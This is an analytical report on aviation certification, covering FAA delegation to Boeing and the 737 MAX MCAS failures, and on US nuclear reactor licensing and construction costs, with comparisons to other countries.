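FAA rules require that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. In practice, "extremely improbable" means about one chance in a billion per flight hour. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, present this number as a model for AI regulation, which they say has never quantified acceptable risk.

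The number comes from a rough calculation. When regulators adopted it, airliners had a serious accident about once every million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. Less serious failures may happen more often:

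| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew close to their limits, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours. An aircraft that has two and needs only one would lose both in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, provided the failures are independent. But if both computers share a power supply, or run software with the same mistake, one fault can disable both.

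Software also does not wear out, so it has no ordinary failure rate. Regulators instead accept a standard called DO-178C, which governs how a company writes and checks its code. Companies must meet more objectives when an error could do more harm, from 26 for software that can cause only minor trouble to 71 for software that could destroy the aircraft. Engineers must trace each piece of code to a written requirement and each requirement to a test. Suppose a program pushes the nose down if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. At the strictest level, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself.

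Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178C. After the 737 MAX crashes, that is true only in a narrow sense, because DO-178C tests whether software meets its requirements, and the MAX's software met the requirements Boeing had set.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The people who best understand a new airliner usually work for the company that designed it, so for more than 50 years the FAA has let some of the manufacturers' employees check compliance on its behalf. Regulators in other countries do the same. Under a system set up in 2005, the FAA authorises a whole unit inside the company. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but they had a duty to judge its designs as an FAA official would.

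The FAA first decides which findings to keep for itself, in principle those on new or safety-critical features. A representative examines the tests and analyses for the others and decides whether the design meets the rule. The FAA reviews some of that work according to risk. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how this worked at Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certifying the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives, and only six of the engineers were senior.

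Some delegation is hard to avoid, since an agency that did all this work itself would have to hire many of the same specialists. But the representatives' careers depend on the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. FAA unions warned in February 2017 that the agency was moving its engineers from checking designs early to auditing them afterwards, when the engineers were unlikely to catch an unsafe feature.

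### A new aircraft on a 1967 certificate

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose engines were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. Boeing had been planning a new aircraft to replace the 737. In spring 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of replacing it.

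The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, so Boeing could apply for an amended type certificate for the MAX. An amended certificate carries over earlier approvals for the parts of a design that a change doesn't affect. Changed parts must normally meet current rules, but the manufacturer can ask for an exception if compliance would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The most disputed exception concerned warnings to the crew. Since 1982, new airliners have generally had a system that displays faults on a screen and helps pilots see which to deal with first, but the 737 did not. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing warned that adding one would be expensive, put the schedule at risk and require more pilot training. It proposed arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA accepted that argument.

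Experts disagree about how much the amended certificate mattered. A panel of regulators from ten authorities found that the FAA had followed its rule on changed designs, but that the rule considered changes one at a time and neglected their combined effect. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary consulted a range of experts, who all said a new certificate would not have made the MAX safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". A new certificate would probably have forced Boeing to install modern crew alerts, which might have reduced the pilots' confusion. It would not necessarily have exposed the flaw in the flight-control software, because the FAA would still have relied on Boeing's assessment of the danger.

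### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX's larger engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wing. In some conditions this made the nose tend to rise, which can lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

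Boeing originally intended MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 the company extended the software to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far. According to the House Committee, Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told investigators he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

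The rule against catastrophic single faults should have ruled out this design, but Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. Boeing assumed, as federal guidance did, that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a fleet of 4,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, the limit for a major failure allows 120 a year, while the limit for a catastrophic one allows about one in 83 years.

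Boeing had evidence against its assumption. In a November 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the log. The next day the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths from the two crashes to 346.

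The FAA had a chance to act between the two crashes. After the first, it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a similar malfunction, but the directive did not mention MCAS. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

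### What Boeing told the regulator

Boeing had a strong reason to make the MAX seem familiar. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and an authorised representative agreed. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the new version until after the first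 crash.

Boeing replied to the committee that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. The panel of regulators agreed that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of the software, but found that Boeing had given the details in fragments to different FAA offices, so nobody there understood the whole system. At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to.

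In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

### Capture, deception or too few engineers?

The House Committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A regulator's failure is not enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test, which also requires deliberate steering by the industry. The committee's evidence falls into different categories:

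| Evidence | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| FAA staff removed MCAS from the manual without knowing about the 2016 redesign | Missing information |
| Representatives did not pass on the ten-second test | Missing information, made worse by their divided loyalty |
| Six senior engineers oversaw Boeing's unit | Lack of staff and expertise |
| The FAA excused the MAX from modern crew alerts on grounds of cost | A lawful concession, and weak evidence of capture |
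| FAA managers overruled their own specialists on two Boeing safety issues | Fairly strong evidence of capture |
| The FAA delegated more and more work, with the industry's encouragement | Possible capture of policy |

The overruled specialists had objected to the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and to a change in lightning protection on the 787. Managers can have good technical reasons to overrule specialists, but in both cases the staff had documented their objections and the managers sided with Boeing. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56% of responding aircraft certification staff, who were well placed to know, believed that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

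The growth of delegation is harder to judge. The industry wanted more delegation, and a Boeing employee co-chaired the 2012 advisory committee that recommended expanding it. The committee's other co-chair, Ali Bahrami of the FAA, left for the industry's main trade association in 2013 and returned in 2017 as the agency's head of aviation safety. But the FAA also had a public reason to delegate, since it lacked the staff to examine everything and wanted to concentrate on the largest risks.

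The FAA approved MCAS mainly because its engineers did not have the facts, and being misled by a company does not in itself make an agency captured. Capture better explains why the FAA had so few people in a position to find out, and perhaps why it was lenient after the first crash. The two problems need different remedies, because a duty to disclose test results would have helped with MCAS but would do little about agency managers who side with the company when they already know the facts.

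### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and may not delegate findings on critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also prohibits companies from interfering with these employees' work.

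In 2018 Congress told the FAA to create a process for settling certification disputes, in which missed milestones would automatically be escalated to senior managers. The 2020 law repealed this requirement, according to CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, a copy of notes to the federal code. Congress had apparently concluded that pressure to settle disputes quickly was part of the problem.

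The law concentrated on design, but the next serious failure happened in the factory. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The approved design included the bolts, so the failure was in the factory's quality controls and the FAA's supervision of them, not in the design review.

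The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, and in 2026 Boeing was working towards 47. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that a wing shortage was delaying a steady rate of 47. CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* reports that the chief executive was cautious about raising the rate to 52. A new assembly line cleared one regulatory hurdle in November, but it cannot deliver aircraft until the FAA finishes an audit (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

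The FAA has also returned to Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which it had withdrawn for new MAX jets in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. It gave back part of that power in September 2025. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency restored it in July 2026 after an eight-month review. The power covers only whether each finished aircraft matches the approved design.

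The dispute over crew alerts lasted longer. The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Two MAX models missed that date. Congress exempted them, a clear favour to an incumbent, but required Boeing to improve the whole MAX fleet in return. The FAA certified the larger model, the 737-10, on 20 October 2026 (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026), more than nine years after Boeing launched it. According to Boeing (2026), the work included nearly 1,000 test flights and an improved angle-of-attack system. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the approval also triggers the new safety requirements for other MAX jets.

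### Why large jets have two makers

Amended certificates give established manufacturers an advantage that newcomers cannot have. Boeing could sell a 2017 aircraft without a warning system that a new company would have had to install. Airbus benefits in the same way from the A320, which European regulators first certified in 1988. The advantage grows with time as rules change. One argument for the practice is that manufacturers might leave old aircraft unimproved if every improvement required the entire design to meet the latest rules.

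Certification is nevertheless a small part of why only Boeing and Airbus sell large numbers of big airliners. A new design costs many billions of dollars before the first sale, and the early aircraft sell at a loss. By early 2015 Boeing had lost more than $26 billion building 787s, on top of development costs. Airlines prefer to add aircraft that their pilots and mechanics already know. European governments financed Airbus's entry, and American regulators let Boeing buy its last domestic rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997.

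The Canadian company Bombardier won certification for its C Series, a new jet with 100 to 150 seats, in Canada in 2015 and in the United States and Europe in 2016. But development had cost far more than planned, sales were slow, and Boeing asked the US government to impose tariffs on the jet. In 2018 Bombardier gave Airbus control of the programme for a token payment. Certification had taken time and money, but Bombardier completed it and still could not survive in the market on its own. Foreign approval may be a larger obstacle for China's C919, which Chinese regulators certified in 2022. European officials said in 2025 that their review would take another three to six years.

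### Air taxis and the missing rulebook

Electric air taxis take off vertically like a helicopter, then fly on wings, and usually carry about four passengers. Start-ups such as Joby, Archer and Beta have led their development, so air taxis show how certification works for new companies with an unfamiliar product.

The main difficulty for developers of electric air taxis has been that no complete set of rules existed. The FAA at first planned to certify many of these aircraft as small aeroplanes with special conditions. In 2022 it decided to treat them as a separate class, "powered-lift", and set requirements for each design. Joby had to revise the certification basis it had agreed on in 2020, and the FAA published the final criteria for its aircraft only in March 2024. A start-up that spends $40 million a month and has no sales loses $480 million in a year of uncertainty, while Boeing can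 spread such a cost over hundreds of other aircraft.

A Senate bill, S. 3885, would make the certification of advanced air mobility aircraft more predictable. The FAA would have 180 days to publish a certification plan for these aircraft and 270 days to set expected times for steps such as special conditions and exemptions. It would also have to specify which findings it may delegate and which it should keep (Ryan, 2026, *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines*). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 22 July 2026, after adding a requirement that the FAA consult its own inspectors and engineers and the main pilots' union.

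The expected times would not bind the FAA. It could exclude complex or safety-critical questions, and no company could sue over a missed date. The bill therefore avoids much of the deadline pressure that drug reviewers face, but for the same reason it may not speed anything up. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan Curtis bill to update FAA certification process passes Senate committee* (2026) lists Archer, Beta and Boeing among its supporters. Boeing owns an air taxi company, Wisk, so its support is not surprising. Clearer rules would help Boeing, but companies with no other product to sell would probably benefit most.

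### How much safety comes from certification

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. American airlines had a single passenger death from 2010 to 2018, but that figure doesn't reflect the MAX crashes because both involved foreign airlines. A country can therefore have an excellent accident record while aircraft that its regulator approved are crashing elsewhere.

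Certification is only one of several possible causes of the long decline in accidents. Jet engines proved more reliable than piston engines. Pilots began to train in simulators and learned to challenge a captain's mistakes, and radar gave controllers a better picture of the traffic. The FAA also ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots of high ground or other aircraft nearby. Many of these changes came from accident investigations and operating rules, and would have been possible without FAA review of aircraft designs.

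Differences between countries suggest that operations matter a great deal. Airlines worldwide fly the same Boeing and Airbus models, with the same type certificates. Yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the most dangerous group of countries were about 36 times as likely to die as those in the safest group. Aircraft design cannot explain most of that gap, but it may explain part of the improvement in safety that every group has seen over time.

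Oster and Zorn found a sharp fall in accidents that began with equipment failure, which is what one would expect if designs were improving. Manufacturers had their own reasons to improve them, including lawsuits and the loss of customers after a crash. But Boeing still relied on one sensor, and regulators, who lacked the facts during certification, did not prevent it. When regulators re-examined the MAX over 20 months with the full details of MCAS, they made Boeing compare both sensors, limit the software to one activation per event, and ensure that pilots could always overpower it.

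## Nuclear licensing and the cost of American reactors

Once the FAA has approved an airliner's design, the manufacturer can build hundreds of copies. American utilities had to license each nuclear plant separately, and they usually started building before anyone had finished the design. They ordered 31 reactors in 1967. After 1978 they ordered none for about 30 years, and many of the reactors they completed in the 1980s cost several times as much as those of the early 1970s. Supporters of nuclear power often blame the licensing system. If they are right, nuclear power is a clear case of regulation destroying a useful industry.

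### A promoter that was also the regulator

Until 1954 the federal government, through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. It required the AEC to continue making weapons, encourage civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, Walker (2000), then historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls these functions in many respects "inseparable and incompatible".

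In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts thought there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there safely. While AEC staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it voted three to one to approve construction. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cooling fault later melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

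Congress had ordered the AEC to promote the nuclear industry, so the agency's leniency is not good evidence of regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The utilities were hesitant. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and General Electric said it would stop work on one plant unless the government offered more coverage. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of public insurance. The same law made the experts' reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

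### Two licences for each reactor

A utility first applied for a construction permit. The design could be incomplete as long as the application gave "reasonable assurance" that the utility could build and run the plant without undue risk. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) staff and outside experts reviewed the application, and opponents could challenge it at a hearing. When the plant was nearly finished, the utility applied for an operating licence, and the staff checked whether the final design met the safety requirements.

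American reactors originally needed one permit for construction and a separate license for operation. This allowed companies to start building while engineers were still learning about the technology, but a utility could also spend large sums on a plant before finding out whether regulators would let it operate.

The system came under strain in the 1960s. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to attract other customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Manufacturers were soon designing reactors of 1,000 megawatts, although they had run only units of about 200 megawatts or less. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial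 Nuclear Power* (2017), utilities had ordered 70,000 megawatts of capacity before the first full-scale commercial plants began operating.

Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, but its regulatory staff grew by only 50%. By Walker's account, the average review for a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. Longstreth and colleagues report a much steeper rise, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Opponents mounted a major challenge at one hearing in 1966 and at nine in 1970.

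Larger reactors also raised a new safety problem. Engineers had assumed that if the fuel in a small reactor melted, the containment building, a thick shell of steel and concrete, would keep the radioactive material inside. They were less sure of this for a large reactor, so safety depended more on the emergency cooling system. In experiments on a tiny model reactor in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break that had drained the reactor. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the AEC had not expected the result and tried to keep it from the public. It eventually had to hold hearings on emergency cooling, which took 135 days over a year and a half. The AEC's secrecy had damaged its credibility, but regulators could not responsibly have ignored the question of whether emergency cooling would work.

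### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC feared that this would slow licensing, so it decided to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider environmental issues at hearings only if someone raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act".

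The AEC now had to carry out its own environmental review for each plant. Longstreth and colleagues estimate that this delayed pending decisions by about two years. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a 1977 study that counted 88 affected reactors. The AEC's attempt to save time may have caused more delay than a fuller review would have at the start. The ruling also shows that the courts could check the regulator, although in this case they made it stricter.

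By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted to separate its promotion from its regulation. Critics thought the AEC was too close to the industry, while President Nixon wanted faster licensing during the oil crisis. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over regulation on 19 January 1975, and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

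Safety requirements multiplied in the 1970s. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites the energy analyst Charles Komanoff's count of official guides to acceptable design and construction, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. There were good reasons for many of the changes. Regulators had found that earthquakes and tornadoes threatened more sites than they had expected. In 1975, a technician using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

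But the new requirements often applied to plants already under construction. Separating two sets of cables is easy on a drawing, but once the walls are up, workers may have to remove finished cables, cut new openings and reroute pipes that are in the way.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from one of its two reactors. The operators misread the signs and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, however, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor.

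The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It then introduced stricter training for operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and began collecting fault reports more systematically. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants before the accident, but nobody had passed the information on.

The NRC also required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of a reactor, which gave state governments a way to obstruct plants they opposed. New York refused to help plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed never to run the completed reactor commercially. When Massachusetts refused to help plan for Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire, the NRC changed its rules so it could accept the utility's own plan, and Seabrook opened.

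Later reactors took far longer to finish than earlier ones. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first unit went from construction permit to operating licence in six years, from 1970 to 1976, while the second took thirteen, from 1974 to 1987.

The NRC allowed more than 40 reactors to run at full power in the nine years after August 1980, so the Three Mile Island accident did not end licensing. The industry's decline had already begun by then, since 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

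### What the reactors cost

Researchers usually compare plants by their overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it in a single night and pay no interest. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the pro-nuclear research group where two of them worked, says that this was 58% of all reactors built worldwide. For the United States, they found four periods, some of which overlap:

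| Reactors | Construction began | Overnight cost, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Early demonstration plants | 1954–68 | Fell about 14% a year |
| Plants sold at a fixed price | 1964–67 | Fell about 13% a year |
| Plants finished before Three Mile Island | 1967–72 | Rose about 23% a year |
| Plants finished after Three Mile Island | 1968–78 | Rose 5% to 10% a year |

A plant from the 1960s cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, while the most expensive of those finished after the Three Mile Island accident cost nearly $11,000. According to Pielke's summary of the figures, the median plant under construction when the accident happened in March 1979 cost 2.8 times as much as earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

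That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the accident. Costs were already rising by 23% a year, fast enough to double in little more than three years, so plants started later would have cost more anyway. Among reactors started in the same year, those that ran into trouble were also more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened, so some of the cost difference may have existed before the NRC changed any rules.

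According to one estimate cited by the Institute for Progress, the safety changes after the accident added 10% to the labour cost and 15% to the material cost of a new plant. The equipment itself therefore explains little of the 2.8-fold difference. Making the changes in half-built plants was probably much more expensive, though some plants managed it far better than others. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction when the accident happened, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

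Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticise the study for leaving out interest, which is a large expense for a plant that takes ten years to build. They also say that its figure of €73 billion for France's reactors is too low, and calculate €83 billion when all the engineering and labour is included, and €106 billion with interest. They complained that nobody could check the study's data, which the Breakthrough Institute has since published.

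Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey and colleagues replied that costs rose from the 1970s onwards in every country in the data except South Korea. Both have a point, since costs rose in most countries but the increase in the United States was exceptionally large. American policy is more likely to explain the size of that increase than the general rise in costs.

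### Where the extra money went

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined why American costs rose, using data on 107 plants. The cost of a plant more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Combining all the designs might have hidden progress within each one, so they also examined the four most common designs separately. Costs rose for all four as companies built more of them.

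They then divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 categories and measured how each changed between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These include engineers' and supervisors' salaries, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the materials, equipment and labour that go directly into the plant.

Regulation can contribute to the 72% too, because redesigning a plant to meet a new rule adds indirect costs. The utility has to pay engineers to draw the new design, supervisors to oversee the work and inspectors to check it. The analysts who compiled the original data blamed new safety rules and companies' reactions to them, along with rework, rigid quality checks, late designs and low morale.

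The researchers modelled the containment building in more detail and found that its cost more than doubled from 1976 to 2017. By their rough estimate, about 30% of the increase came from safety staff and inspections interfering with construction, 30% from research and redesign, and 40% from workers becoming less productive for other reasons. Much of the increase came from a new design with thicker steel, adopted partly for safety, and the researchers couldn't separate that motive from others. The 30% attributed to safety staff and inspections also covers only this building, which accounts for about 3% to 4% of the plant's total cost. The Institute for Progress mistakenly treats it as regulation's minimum share of the cost increase for whole plants.

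The fall in productivity is clearer. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour on containment buildings fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by 50%. A survey of construction workers in that period found that about three-quarters of their working hours were unproductive. They lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, eight to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly six to redoing work. New rules caused some of the rework, but missing tools are usually the fault of the company running the site.

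Other estimates give regulation a larger role. A 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress found that stricter rules between the late 1960s and mid-1970s increased the cost of a plant by 176%. Regulation's exact share of the total increase is hard to determine because rules, incomplete designs and poor management worsened one another's effects. A well-run site with a finished design could meet a new requirement much more cheaply than a chaotic one.

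### How a delay adds interest

A delay can make a reactor much more expensive even if nothing about the plant changes. Suppose a utility builds one with an overnight cost of $5 billion. It borrows $1 billion at the end of each year for five years at 10% interest, and repays nothing until the plant opens. The first billion grows to $1.46 billion over four years, the second gathers interest for three years, and so on. When the plant is finished, the utility owes $6.1 billion.

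If the plant is finished on time but has to wait four more years for its operating licence, the debt grows by 10% a year and reaches $8.9 billion. If the delay comes from slower construction instead, with the same $5 billion spread evenly over nine years, the total is $7.5 billion, because the utility borrows much of the money later.

| Schedule | Total cost at 5% interest | Total cost at 10% interest |
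|---|---|---|
| Built in five years, opens at once | $5.5 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Built slowly over nine years | $6.1 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Built in five years, then waits four | $6.7 billion | $8.9 billion |

The overnight cost is $5 billion in every case, so a study that uses only overnight costs would show no difference between them. The late operating licence was the most expensive part of the two-step system, because opponents and regulators could delay a plant after its owner had borrowed nearly all the money.

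### France and South Korea

France and South Korea also require licences for their reactors, but both built them more cheaply than the United States did. France completed 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000. The 34 nearly identical units in its first large series typically took five and a half to seven and a half years each. The state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), was the only customer, and it refused to change a design partway through a series. Its head recalled that the company saved engineers' good ideas for the next series.

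South Korea's first reactor, which was imported, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. By the late 1990s the country had reduced the cost to $1,690, and its more recent reactors have cost up to $2,061. A single state-owned company designs, builds and runs them, repeating the same basic design. The figures come from that company and have had no independent audit, so the size of the decline is uncertain. A 2012 scandal over parts certificates delayed several plants.

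American utilities, by contrast, bought reactors from four competing manufacturers and adapted them to each site, so lessons from one plant were often of little use at the next. This variation arose partly because there were dozens of separate utilities, which licensing reform would not have changed. But licensing also made standardisation harder, because even identical plants would have had to change whenever the rules did.

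A single buyer and a stable design do not guarantee success either. EDF began building a new type of reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and planned to finish in five years. It connected the plant to the grid in December 2024, at about four times the original cost estimate. French regulators changed some requirements during construction, but the company was also out of practice because it had not started building a reactor for more than a decade.

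### Demand, interest rates and monopoly utilities

In the 1960s American electricity use was doubling about every ten years, and utilities ordered reactors expecting this to continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth slowed to roughly 3% a year. A region that used 10,000 megawatts in 1973 and expected to need 20,000 by 1983 would need only about 13,400, so it could cancel nearly two-thirds of the power plants it had planned, however quickly the government licensed them. Utilities also cancelled many coal plants in these years, which is hard to attribute to nuclear regulation.

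Borrowing also became more expensive. In the autumn of 1981, even the most creditworthy American companies paid about 15% on long-term bonds. High rates hurt projects that were already late the most, so they multiplied the cost of regulatory delay. In Washington State, the estimated cost of a group of reactors rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion. Their owner cancelled several and defaulted on about $2 billion of bonds.

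The way utilities set their prices also affected reactor costs. Most utilities had a local monopoly, and state commissions let them charge enough to cover their costs and earn a return on their investment. Utilities that expected customers to pay for their mistakes had little reason to avoid them. As costs rose in the 1980s, some commissions judged part of the spending wasteful and refused to let utilities charge customers for it. This protected customers but made new reactors much riskier for investors.

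Natural gas was scarce in the 1970s, and a 1978 law restricted its use in new power plants, so cheap gas is a poor explanation for the decline in that decade. It became important later, because gas plants were quick and cheap to build in the 1990s, and many utilities dropped plans for new reactors when gas prices fell sharply after 2008.

The claim that licensing stopped nuclear power in the United States is therefore too strong. Licensing probably made reactors much more expensive, especially when rules changed during construction, and utilities would probably have finished more of them without those costs. But slower demand and high interest rates would have ended the boom of the 1960s even if the regulator had been much more efficient.

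It is also hard to find a company that gained from the system as airlines did from the Civil Aeronautics Board. The utilities already had monopolies, and strict reactor licensing left the four manufacturers with almost no American customers for new plants. The rules may have favoured coal producers, but the main campaigners for stricter rules were environmentalists, scientists and local residents.

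### Vogtle under a combined licence

In 1989 the NRC introduced an alternative to the two-step process, meant to prevent another case like Shoreham, which was built but never operated commercially. A utility can submit a complete design and receive a combined licence to build and operate the plant. Before the utility starts the reactor, the NRC only has to confirm that it has built what the licence describes.

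Georgia Power and its partners used the new process for two reactors at the Vogtle plant, near Augusta. They chose the AP1000, a Westinghouse design with far fewer valves, pumps and pipes than older models. According to S&P Global (2024), the application for a site permit was filed in August 2006, and the NRC issued the combined licence in February 2012. The licence was the first construction approval for a new American reactor in more than 30 years.

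The owners of Plant Vogtle in Georgia expected to spend $14 billion on two new reactors and open them in 2016 and 2017, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). The reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024. WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* puts the total cost at nearly $35 billion, including $3.7 billion that Westinghouse paid to leave the project after going bankrupt. The owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

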